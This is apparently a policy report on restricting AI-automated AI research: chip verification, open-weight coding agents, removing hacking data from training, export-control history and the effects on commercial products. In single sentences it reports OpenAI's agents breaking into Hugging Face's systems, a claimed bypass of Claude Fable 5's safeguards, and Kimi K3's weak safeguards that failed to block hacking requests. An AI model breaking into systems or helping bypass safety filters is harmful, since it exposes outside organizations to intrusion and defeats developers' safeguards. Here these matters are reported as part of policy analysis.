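Spot checks could confirm that a group of chips had run a certain model on certain requests, but not why. The same requests might come from customers or from a reinforcement learning run. An AI inspector with access to the company's other records could check whether the company later trained on the outputs. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, even though one of them would probably have built it.

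None of these technologies is mature, and IFP says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure features in chips would take another two to five years to develop if they are to withstand a capable government, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Factory tracking, registers and inspections of declared sites depend much less on new technology, but they do not distinguish experiments from serving models.

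Anthropic thinks violations of an AI agreement would be much harder to detect than violations of earlier arms control agreements. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses equipment that has many other purposes. A country or company that secretly continued while others paused could also take the lead. Governments took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier treaties, and Anthropic doesn't expect to have that long. A single company could pause immediately, but that would mainly change which company was ahead.

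IFP proposes that government, industry and philanthropic funders form a consortium to develop the missing technology. Industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead it jointly. The consortium would give engineers AI hardware for testing, offer prizes, and build a data center that outsiders could fully verify. In one competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use small clusters, then win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching another team doing so. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to start locating foreign computing power now, because verifying declared sites is of little use if a country has large undeclared ones.

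IFP expects that governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers if they wanted a reliable agreement before this technology was ready. The draft treaty likewise requires operators to switch off chips, including any that serve customers, where inspectors cannot rule out forbidden training.

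## Dealing with open-weight coding models

Anthropic could filter AI research out of customers' requests to Claude Fable 5 because every request passed through computers that Anthropic controlled. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because users can run it on their own computers. The best open-weight coding models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so if only sellers enforced a restriction, users could switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

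### Running an agent without its seller

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest coding model, on November 4, 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and gives a few commands that start the model on a user's own server. Moonshot doesn't see what that user asks for, and it can't close the user's account, tighten a filter or repair a dangerous fault in the user's copy. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

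Users can also remove the developer's limits. Forkast warned about this when Moonshot released the previous model, Kimi K3, and added that people could run copies on machines with no internet connection. K3's safeguards were already weak. British and American government testers found that they did not block requests for help with hacking, according to The Decoder.

A model of this size is still hard to run at home. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 18 H100s just to hold the model in memory. The draft treaty would allow only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Users can compress the model further, but many will rent it from a cloud company, which could screen requests as Anthropic does, though users refused by one host could move to another. The hardware obstacle also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a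 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

The possible dividing lines depend on the seller to different degrees.

| Line | Commercial agent on the seller's computers | Downloaded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The seller can screen every request | Only the user, or a host if there is one, can see the requests |
| Autonomy | The seller can lock the approval settings | The user controls the settings, but a large cluster can still log its jobs |
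| User | Inspectors examine the frontier company | Unchanged, if the rule covers every agent the company uses |
| Experiment compute | Inspectors count chips and hours | Unchanged |

A law could still forbid a start-up to search for better training recipes with a downloaded agent, but to enforce it the government would need a whistleblower or a search of the start-up's computers. Restricting agents according to who uses them works much better, because inspectors look at a frontier company's systems, whoever made the agent. The rule must explicitly cover agents from any developer. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot ran most of its own tests with Kimi inside Claude Code. If a law restricted only a frontier company's use of its own models, its staff could keep using their familiar tool with Kimi in it.

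### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight release, Raschka finds the first day a public closed model reached the same score on the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Several other leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

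The lag grows between releases. By December 3, Kimi's score of 337 was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, shows the same pattern. Kimi scored 55 at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

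On coding alone, the gap at launch was very small. Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Maier cautions that these scores are not directly comparable, because Moonshot took some rivals' scores from leaderboards and company documents and produced others itself.

Other measures give longer lags. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its Capabilities Index since January. The lag in months depends on how points are converted into time. Epoch AI also estimates that the closed frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, as similar overall to a closed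 model from the previous December. Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the longest estimate of the lag. It found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide to the lag on unfamiliar research problems.

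Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, this lag would mean that open-weight models can handle tasks of about 17 hours when closed models can handle 40. By this rough estimate, anyone can now download an agent that completes about half of well-specified engineering tasks that take a skilled person two working days.

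### When a research ability becomes downloadable

These lags allow a rough forecast:

date = today + doubling time × log2(target length / current length) + lag.

Suppose a regulator is worried about agents that can complete half of the well-specified research engineering tasks that take a skilled person a working month (160 hours). METR's November results put the best public models at about 40 hours. Two more doublings would take 7.2 months, so a closed model would reach 160 hours in late June 2027. The table adds the different lags for open-weight models to that date.

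| Assumed lag | Basis | When people could download the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Late August 2027 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average | Late October 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's estimate for hacking | Late December 2027 to late January 2028 |
| 8 to 10 months | Private benchmarks | Late February to late April 2028 |

These dates assume that closed models keep improving at the present rate and that developers keep publishing their best weights. The second assumption is less secure, because a company can change its policy at any time. The forecast also covers only work that a program can check, and there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for research judgement.

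Staff at frontier companies would have the ability before June because they use models before release, so a rule for those companies would need to be ready some months before the first date in the table. A rule that kept the ability out of commercial products would start to lose its effect on people outside those companies two to ten months after closed models gained it.

### Leaving a skill out of the training data

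Since a developer can't limit an open-weight model after release, it might try to produce one that lacks the dangerous skill. Moonshot attempted this with hacking. Its engineers saw that Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, though nobody had set out to teach it. They traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. They removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

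Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. For each task, the model received the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. It had to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. The version trained on the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

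Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had failed 66.7% of the time, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had a similar experience. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's hacking skills "emergent" and attributing every gain to further training of the same base model. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is unsafe already knows much of what an attacker needs, and the same is probably true of models.

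AI research skill would be hard to leave out of an open-weight coding model. A developer could remove machine-learning papers, training code, experiment logs and exercises that reward an agent for improving a model. The agent would still learn to read error messages, test one setting at a time and speed up slow programs. Claude used these skills to diagnose crashing training jobs. The agent could also look up the missing papers while it worked, and anyone with the weights and enough chips could train the skill back in.

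A rough calculation suggests this might achieve little. Moonshot's removal reduced the hacking score by about a tenth. If removing research material reduced Claude Fable 5's PostTrainBench score by the same proportion, the score would fall from 41.8% to about 37.4%. The best score on that test rose by about 2.9 points a month between September 2025 and August 2026, so the loss would equal about six weeks of progress. The true effect could be much larger or smaller, because Moonshot's experiment did not measure research skill.

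A developer could measure the effect of removing research material by repeating Moonshot's comparison. It would train one version of a model with the material and one without, then test both on PostTrainBench and on ordinary bug reports. If removal sharply lowered the PostTrainBench score but barely changed the bug-report score, the objection that coding and AI research are one skill would be much weaker. The best subjects to remove are specialized ones such as chip design, which also suit a narrow task list. Removing everything about machine learning would make the product much less useful to, for example, a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model.

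### Improving the software and improving the model

People outside the frontier companies have already built agents that improve AI systems in different ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research project, was a coding agent that rewrote its own program. It proposed a change, tested the new version on programming tasks and kept versions that worked as starting points for further changes. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Its language model stayed the same throughout, so the project found better ways to use an existing model but did not produce a more capable one.

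AutoResearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, does train models. *The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person writes instructions in one file, and the agent edits the training code in another. The agent then trains a small language model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old code and tries something else. One machine could run up to 288 such experiments a day. If that machine were a single H100, about 34,000 experiments would together use the amount of computing at which the draft treaty's oversight of a training run begins.

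He and colleagues argue that agents search well over short experiments but are poor at judging evidence over a long project. For example, an overnight search might improve a model's score on an English benchmark while making the model worse in other languages. A person still has to choose the goal and decide whether a gain is real.

Kimi K3.1 Pro can run longer projects of this kind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a test in which the model built a simulation of a human body and trained a controller to make it walk. At first the body collapsed within seconds. Over 167 rounds, Kimi analyzed the results and refined the controller until the body walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to fix the arm movements, Kimi ran separate tests of the simulator's physics instead. This is one example that Moonshot chose, but it shows Kimi changing its approach after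 repeated failures, which the agents with $3,000 budgets did badly.

A third way to use open weights is to train an existing model further. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, a start-up, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that the AI company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for a new one. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro itself by further training K3, which shows how large the gains can be without training a new model from scratch. But Moonshot used substantially more computing power for that stage than it had for K3, and most people who download the model could not do the same.

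### Whether a downloaded agent can advance the frontier

Open-weight models defeat any restriction meant to keep people from getting capable research agents. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to remove AI research skill from their products, researchers could use Kimi instead, and the main effect would be that the companies lose customers. This is a strong argument against a capability threshold for commercial agents and against a task list that only sellers enforce.

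The availability of open-weight models is a much weaker objection to a rule meant to slow the frontier, because frontier research requires more than an agent. By the formula that Tadepalli used, a start-up with as much research labor as a frontier company but a thousandth of its experiment compute would progress at about 4% of the company's pace. To keep up, it would need about 285 times as much research labor. Downloaded agents could supply some of that labor, but they also run on chips. The formula may not hold under conditions so different from those it describes. Even so, a method discovered in a small experiment advances the frontier only when someone applies it in a large training run.

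Moonshot came within 64 days of a frontier score despite a shortage of computing power, which might suggest that a developer can manage with much less of it. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply scale up compute and had to focus on "fundamental research and efficiency". The shortage led Moonshot to stop taking new subscriptions three days after announcing K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

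The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of secretly training on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. If the accusations are true, Moonshot's own efficiency explains less of its success. Moonshot is also a large developer, so its experience is weak evidence of what a few people with a downloaded agent could do. In every comparison Raschka made, the open-weight model was catching up to a score that a closed model had already reached.

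A foreign company with its own large clusters is the difficult case. Restricting American products would not stop it, because it can download the best open-weight agent, use it without restriction and test the results at scale.

### Release thresholds and limits on distillation

Governments could try to prevent the most capable weights from becoming public. Such a rule could also affect the many people who use open-weight models for reasons unrelated to AI research. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. These models are small, so a well-chosen threshold would exempt them. But Hugging Face used a large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier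 on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, who counters that attackers can change their methods in a week while a hospital cannot.

Another argument for open weights is that they limit how far public models fall behind the ones companies use internally. IFP warns that a company whose agents accelerate its research could keep widening this gap, which would give it a great deal of power. Open-weight models also let outside researchers study a capable agent without asking its developer for access.

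A release threshold would require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, since publication is irreversible, and to withhold them if the model was too good at AI research. Moonshot applies a loose version of this idea to hacking. It says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A threshold set relative to closed models rises whenever they improve, so it only delays the release of an ability. It also treats open and closed models of equal ability as equally risky, although a closed model's seller can still monitor its users.

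A fixed threshold would prevent releases only in countries that adopted it. For example, a US law against publishing any model that scored above 320 on the Progress Index would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, which scored 323, but not the Chinese company Moonshot, which had released a model that scored 337 four weeks earlier. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open ones, and export law largely exempts published software.

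A rule about weights would also miss other things developers publish. With Kimi K3, Moonshot released fast chip routines, a library for communication between chips and tools for running many agents at once, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Some of these could help a developer train models without using Kimi.

The other option is to slow the developers of open-weight models by limiting distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. IFP recommends that several US agencies and Congress help companies counter unauthorized distillation by rivals. A seller can verify its customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests. It can also have its model refuse requests that would reveal the skill a rival wants to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain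 why K3 was well behind American models at hacking. Closed models often refuse hacking requests, which may have left less to copy. If so, a filter like Fable 5's on AI research might slow the spread of research skill as well as limit customers' use of it.

The delay from blocking distillation would probably be short. Moonshot attributes Kimi's later rise in hacking skill to its own further training. Developers can also distill from open-weight models without a seller monitoring their requests. A seller that looks for distillers will sometimes suspect ordinary customers, since a business collecting thousands of coding answers to train its own small model sends much the same requests as a rival.

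## What export controls on dual-use software show about separating uses

Governments were trying to restrict some uses of software while allowing others long before anyone sold a coding agent. Their main tool has been the export control, a law that requires a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Dual-use software has both ordinary civilian uses and uses that a state wants to restrict. For example, encryption can protect a bank's payments or hide an army's orders. Spies can use a program that breaks into computers, and so can companies looking for weak points in their own networks.

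### Encryption and the length of a key

Until 1996, the US State Department classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and asked the department whether he needed a license to publish it. According to a later appeals court opinion, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999), officials told him he needed one for his paper, his program and a version of the program written out in English, and he sued.

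In December 1996, the U.S. government moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), defined the software by its function, the capacity to encrypt information on a computer. The conditions for export depended partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message.

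| Product | Conditions for export under the 1996 rule |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One government review, which could take as little as seven days |
| Products with keys of up to 56 bits | Allowed for two years if the maker committed to developing "recoverable" products, with renewal every six months |
| Recoverable products, which let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge | One review, then export to all but seven countries |
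| Everything else | A license for every destination except Canada, case by case |

The rule exempted encryption code printed in a book but covered the same code on a disk. It also denied encryption the usual exemption for publicly available software. Companies could not argue that foreign buyers already had equivalent products, because President Clinton had determined that exports might still do harm.

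Regulators could use key length to set an exact threshold, but faster computers soon made it obsolete. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds. Encryption that could be exported freely was therefore too weak to protect a foreign bank's customers.

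The rule also faced a First Amendment challenge. The government argued on appeal that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. In May 1999, two of the three judges rejected this argument because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain their methods to one another. They also found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

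That September, the court's chief judge ordered the opinion withdrawn so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government loosened the rule before the panel could do so, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the question. In April 2000, however, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published that January, ended the sorting of most products by strength. It let companies export any encryption product to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, except in seven countries on the State Department's terrorism list (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2000). The department also announced that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a license to work on encryption in the United States. In October,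 a second rule with the same title dropped the distinction between government and other customers for the European Union and eight more countries.

Companies can now export mass-market encryption products to most countries without an individual license. A product qualifies if it is on general sale, users can install it without much help, and users can't easily change its encryption. Published encryption source code is mostly outside the regulations, though publishers must still notify the government if the code uses nonstandard cryptography. The rules have become workable for business largely because regulators no longer try to keep strong encryption from most foreign users.

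A coding agent would probably pass the same mass-market test. Anyone can buy Claude Code online and install it, and customers cannot change the underlying model. Anthropic's researchers use the same product, so an exemption for mass-market agents would exempt the tool that a restriction on automated research was meant to cover.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own law. In December 2013, the group added tools for "intrusion software" to these lists, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

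To count as intrusion software, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The list exempts debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection, and software that owners install to track their devices.

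The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement put export controls on the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not on the intrusion software itself. This was meant to restrict spyware sellers without restricting their victims, who might otherwise need a license to carry an infected laptop across a border.

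But security researchers also need that knowledge. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To prove that the flaw is serious, the researcher writes a short program that uses it to run outside instructions, then explains to the company how the program works. The company needs that explanation to repair its browser, but the program fits the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation is an export of knowledge for developing such software.

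The Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 would have required an export license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Commerce would normally have refused licenses for products with zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The department received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. A company with security staff in several countries could have needed permission for its own employees to discuss a flaw.

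Commerce never adopted the draft, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members agreed to exempt technical knowledge that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack, as well as tools that only deliver authorized updates. They also replaced "operation" with "command and control", which fits an attacker directing spyware better than a company testing its own defenses.

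The US issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It keeps the broad control but adds a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a license, provided they meet its conditions. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries that raise security concerns, such as China and Russia. It also limits exports to private customers in those countries, but allows some to banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and some for fixing flaws or responding to attacks.

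The exception does not apply, even for an eligible customer, if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's permission. This condition separates a team that a bank hires to break into its own network from a spy who uses the same program to break into a network without permission.

The owner's consent does not separate restricted from permitted uses in AI research. When a frontier AI company has agents improve its next model, the company owns the code and the model, rents or owns the chips, and has approved the work. Exemptions based on the purpose of the work transfer better. A restriction on automated research could exempt work to fix a dangerous fault or respond to an incident, much as the Wassenaar countries exempted the repair of security flaws.

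However, the US took more than eight years after the Wassenaar entry to produce a working rule, which is far too long for a technology that changes as fast as coding agents.

### Model weights and access to Fable 5

In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some AI models to the US control list. The change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as a break with traditional practice because it required licenses for exports to every country, though with easier terms for some. The entry for weights covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could use a license exception.

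The definition was simple to apply because it combined a number with an identifiable object, the file of parameters. Customers who used a model over the internet never received the file, so the control would hardly have affected them. But closed models weaker than open-weight ones were exempt, and open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months, so a newly controlled model might have stayed controlled for less than a year.

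The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to begin complying, so nobody found out how the rule would work in practice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". The withdrawal is evidence of political opposition, mostly to the rule's limits on chips, but we can learn little from it about whether a control on weights can spare commercial users.

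The next American attempt controlled access instead of a file. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took the models offline as a result, which the Associated Press confirmed in a report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees.

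Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to sort users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An order about foreigners therefore cut off American businesses too.

An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Businesses ask coding agents to do this every day. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. The two sides could describe the same output so differently because a list of flaws can help both defenders and attackers.

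The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review reports that Commerce relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence uses by customers in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not identify the military use. Commerce applied a rule about end use, meaning what the recipient will do with a product, to people regardless of what they would do with it.

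Commerce also had to treat a chatbot's answer as an export. If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, US law counts this as an export to the engineer's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or the code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that a rival could copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

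In late June, Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic also introduced a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Thus, after 18 days in which dividing users by nationality had failed, the dispute ended with a filter on tasks.

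### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed the opposite treatment of remote access. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps, programming interfaces or other online software services.

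Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use a Chinese coding agent. The seller needs no export license if the agent runs on its own computers in China and the bank sends requests over the internet, but it might need one to install the same model in a data center in São Paulo. The bank gets the same help with its software either way, but only installation puts a copy of the technology outside China.

Part of China's draft export controls defines agents by their customers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of agents that serve national defense, key information infrastructure or core government work. An agent that repairs a shop's website would not fall under this ban, but a version adapted for a defense ministry would. This test is easier to apply than one based on what an agent can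 do, because a government knows which suppliers it has hired.

Earlier Chinese rules defined technology more broadly, by its function. The law firm Clifford Chance notes that in August 2020 China restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", a phrase that could describe almost any chatbot. A December 2022 draft proposed limiting the restriction to technology for Chinese and minority languages. As in the Wassenaar case, officials wrote too broad a category and then tried to narrow it.

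The 2026 draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. But a new model's weights are not yet public when a developer is about to publish them, so the developer might need a license for the release.

The public consultation closed on November 15, and companies must register certain transfers while they wait for the final list. It is too early to know whether the distinction for remote access will last. Of the four approaches, this one restricts commercial products the least, but it does not restrict customers who use a hosted agent for AI research.

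### Applying the same techniques to a coding agent

A drafter who defines an agent by its function has to choose between what it can do and what its maker designed it to do. The 1996 encryption rule covered software based on what it could do, which worked as a definition because a program either encrypts information or it doesn't. A similar test for agents that can improve AI models would cover every good coding agent.

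The Wassenaar entry's phrase "specially designed" is narrower. It would cover AutoResearch, which exists to improve training code, but probably not Claude Code, whose makers designed it for software in general. The design test would therefore exempt a commercial product that is also the main tool of automated research.

Export law often restricts who may receive a product without restricting the product itself. In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on its Entity List, a register of organizations that American companies need a license to supply. A similar domestic list could name frontier AI companies and their affiliates. A seller with a million business customers could then check their names against the list without reading their requests.

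Names are easier to check than nationalities, but a listed company could still buy through a contractor or reseller. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which advised businesses on the June directive, warned that those businesses might also need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. Under a list-based rule, a consulting firm would have to ensure that its agent was not answering requests on behalf of a frontier company.

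The 2021 intrusion rule restricts exports by end use and applies when the exporter knows or should know of a forbidden use. A seller of coding agents could similarly serve everyone except customers it has reason to believe are automating frontier research. Unlike strict liability, this would not punish a seller for failing to recognize one data-pipeline repair among millions, but it could punish one that kept serving a customer who had sent thousands of requests about a training run on 50,000 chips.

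A seller that hosts an agent can see far more of how customers use it than an exporter who ships a program on a disk. But Reddie points out that rules about use make companies monitor their customers and judge their intentions, even though the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's. A knowledge test also gives sellers a reason not to investigate, unless the law requires a minimum level of checking.

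**License exceptions.** A law could broadly restrict automated research at frontier companies but give standing permission for product maintenance, safety testing and incident response. Staff would keep records instead of applying for approval each time. This would avoid the large number of applications that Google predicted in 2015, but only if the exceptions were ready when the restriction took effect.

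The 1996 encryption rule offers a useful model for product updates. It let makers of approved 56-bit products keep supplying their customers with upgrades that did not strengthen the encryption. An equivalent exception for coding agents would allow bug fixes and security patches that did not make the agent better at AI research. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for encryption, where an inspector could compare two key lengths. Someone would have to run research tests on both versions of the agent, and random variation in the results might hide small improvements.

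Exempting published work would protect universities, open-source maintainers and anyone who wanted to discuss a training method. It would also exempt AutoResearch, which is public, while restricting a private tool that did the same thing less well. The exemption is based on free speech and the difficulty of recalling published work, so whether a tool is exempt is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

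The encryption cases also suggest which parts of a restriction American courts would examine most closely. A law that required researchers to get approval before publishing training code would resemble the licensing scheme that Bernstein challenged. Approval before a company starts a large training run is more like a building permit, which the judges in Bernstein's case distinguished from licenses that directly control expression. Even so, a drafter would be wise to include fixed deadlines, clear standards and a right to go to court, which those judges found missing from the encryption rules.

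### Research that never crosses a border

All of these techniques depend on a transfer. Tech Policy Press notes that export controls developed around separate deliveries of an identifiable item from one party to another, and that they fit badly with a model anyone can call at any time. They fit automated AI research even worse, because it can happen entirely inside one company. The model, chips, engineers and results may all stay in one country, and nobody delivers anything to a customer.

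| Event | US control on weights (2025) | US directive (June 2026) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank abroad uses the agent over the internet | Not covered | License required | Not covered |
| The seller installs the model in a data center abroad | License or exception required | License required | Covered if the model contains restricted technology |
| A frontier company's own citizens use the agent at home to automate research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

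The rule on deemed exports applies inside a company, but it restricts access by nationality rather than by use. Under the June directive, a Canadian engineer on a work visa could not have used Fable 5 to fix an export button in Anthropic's app, while an American colleague could have used it to run a hundred experiments on the next model. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could keep foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worried the government.

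In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access to controlled technology by foreign users. The act would settle part of the dispute over Fable, but it would not cover an American company's use of its own model in the United States. To cover that use, a legislature would have to regulate internal deployment directly.

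A domestic rule would have one advantage over export controls. An exporter has to guess what a customer will do with a product, but a company that automates its own research is both the supplier and the user. Because it chose the project, gave the agent access to the training code and paid for the chips, it could hardly claim that it had no reason to know the end use.

A restriction on automated research would also have a different purpose from export controls, which usually restrict foreigners' access to a technology while domestic companies go on developing it. One stated aim of the 1996 encryption policy, for example, was to keep American manufacturers competitive, and the rule left them free to sell strong encryption at home. A restriction on automated research would apply first to domestic companies, so its drafter could not copy export law's largest exemption, which covers domestic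 use.

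## Working out what a restriction does to commercial products

A domestic rule on internal deployment would not interfere with any sale, but it could still affect customers, because they buy what the researchers produce. According to the objection, no restriction on automated research can leave commercial AI unaffected, which could be true in three ways. A seller might withdraw or limit features of its coding agent. It might have to screen its customers and monitor their work. Or it might do neither but release its next model later because the research had slowed.

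A bank would notice the loss of a feature as soon as its agent refused a job it had done the week before. Under screening, the bank would have to fill in forms, and the seller would read its requests more closely. With a delay, the bank would keep everything it had already bought but wait longer for something better.

### Which rules cause which effect

| Dividing line | Features withdrawn or limited | Customers screened or monitored | Next model delayed |
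|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for products | Yes, often the whole model | No | Only if it also covers internal use |
| Task list enforced by sellers | Yes, for the listed tasks | Yes | Only if it covers the company's own staff |
| Autonomy limit on all AI research | Yes, where sellers lock the settings | Yes, to find the AI research | Yes |
| Rule on frontier companies' internal use | No | Only to catch affiliates and resellers | Yes |
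| Limit on experiment compute | Rarely, if product updates have their own budget | No | Yes |

Screening customers can also be enough to slow a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The reason was security, not automated research, but a law that licensed users of coding agents would work in much the same way, and companies with no interest in AI research would still have to wait for approval.

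Only the options in the last two rows of the table spare existing products, and both delay the next model. A legislator who chooses either one has to know how long the delay might be.

### Calculating the delay

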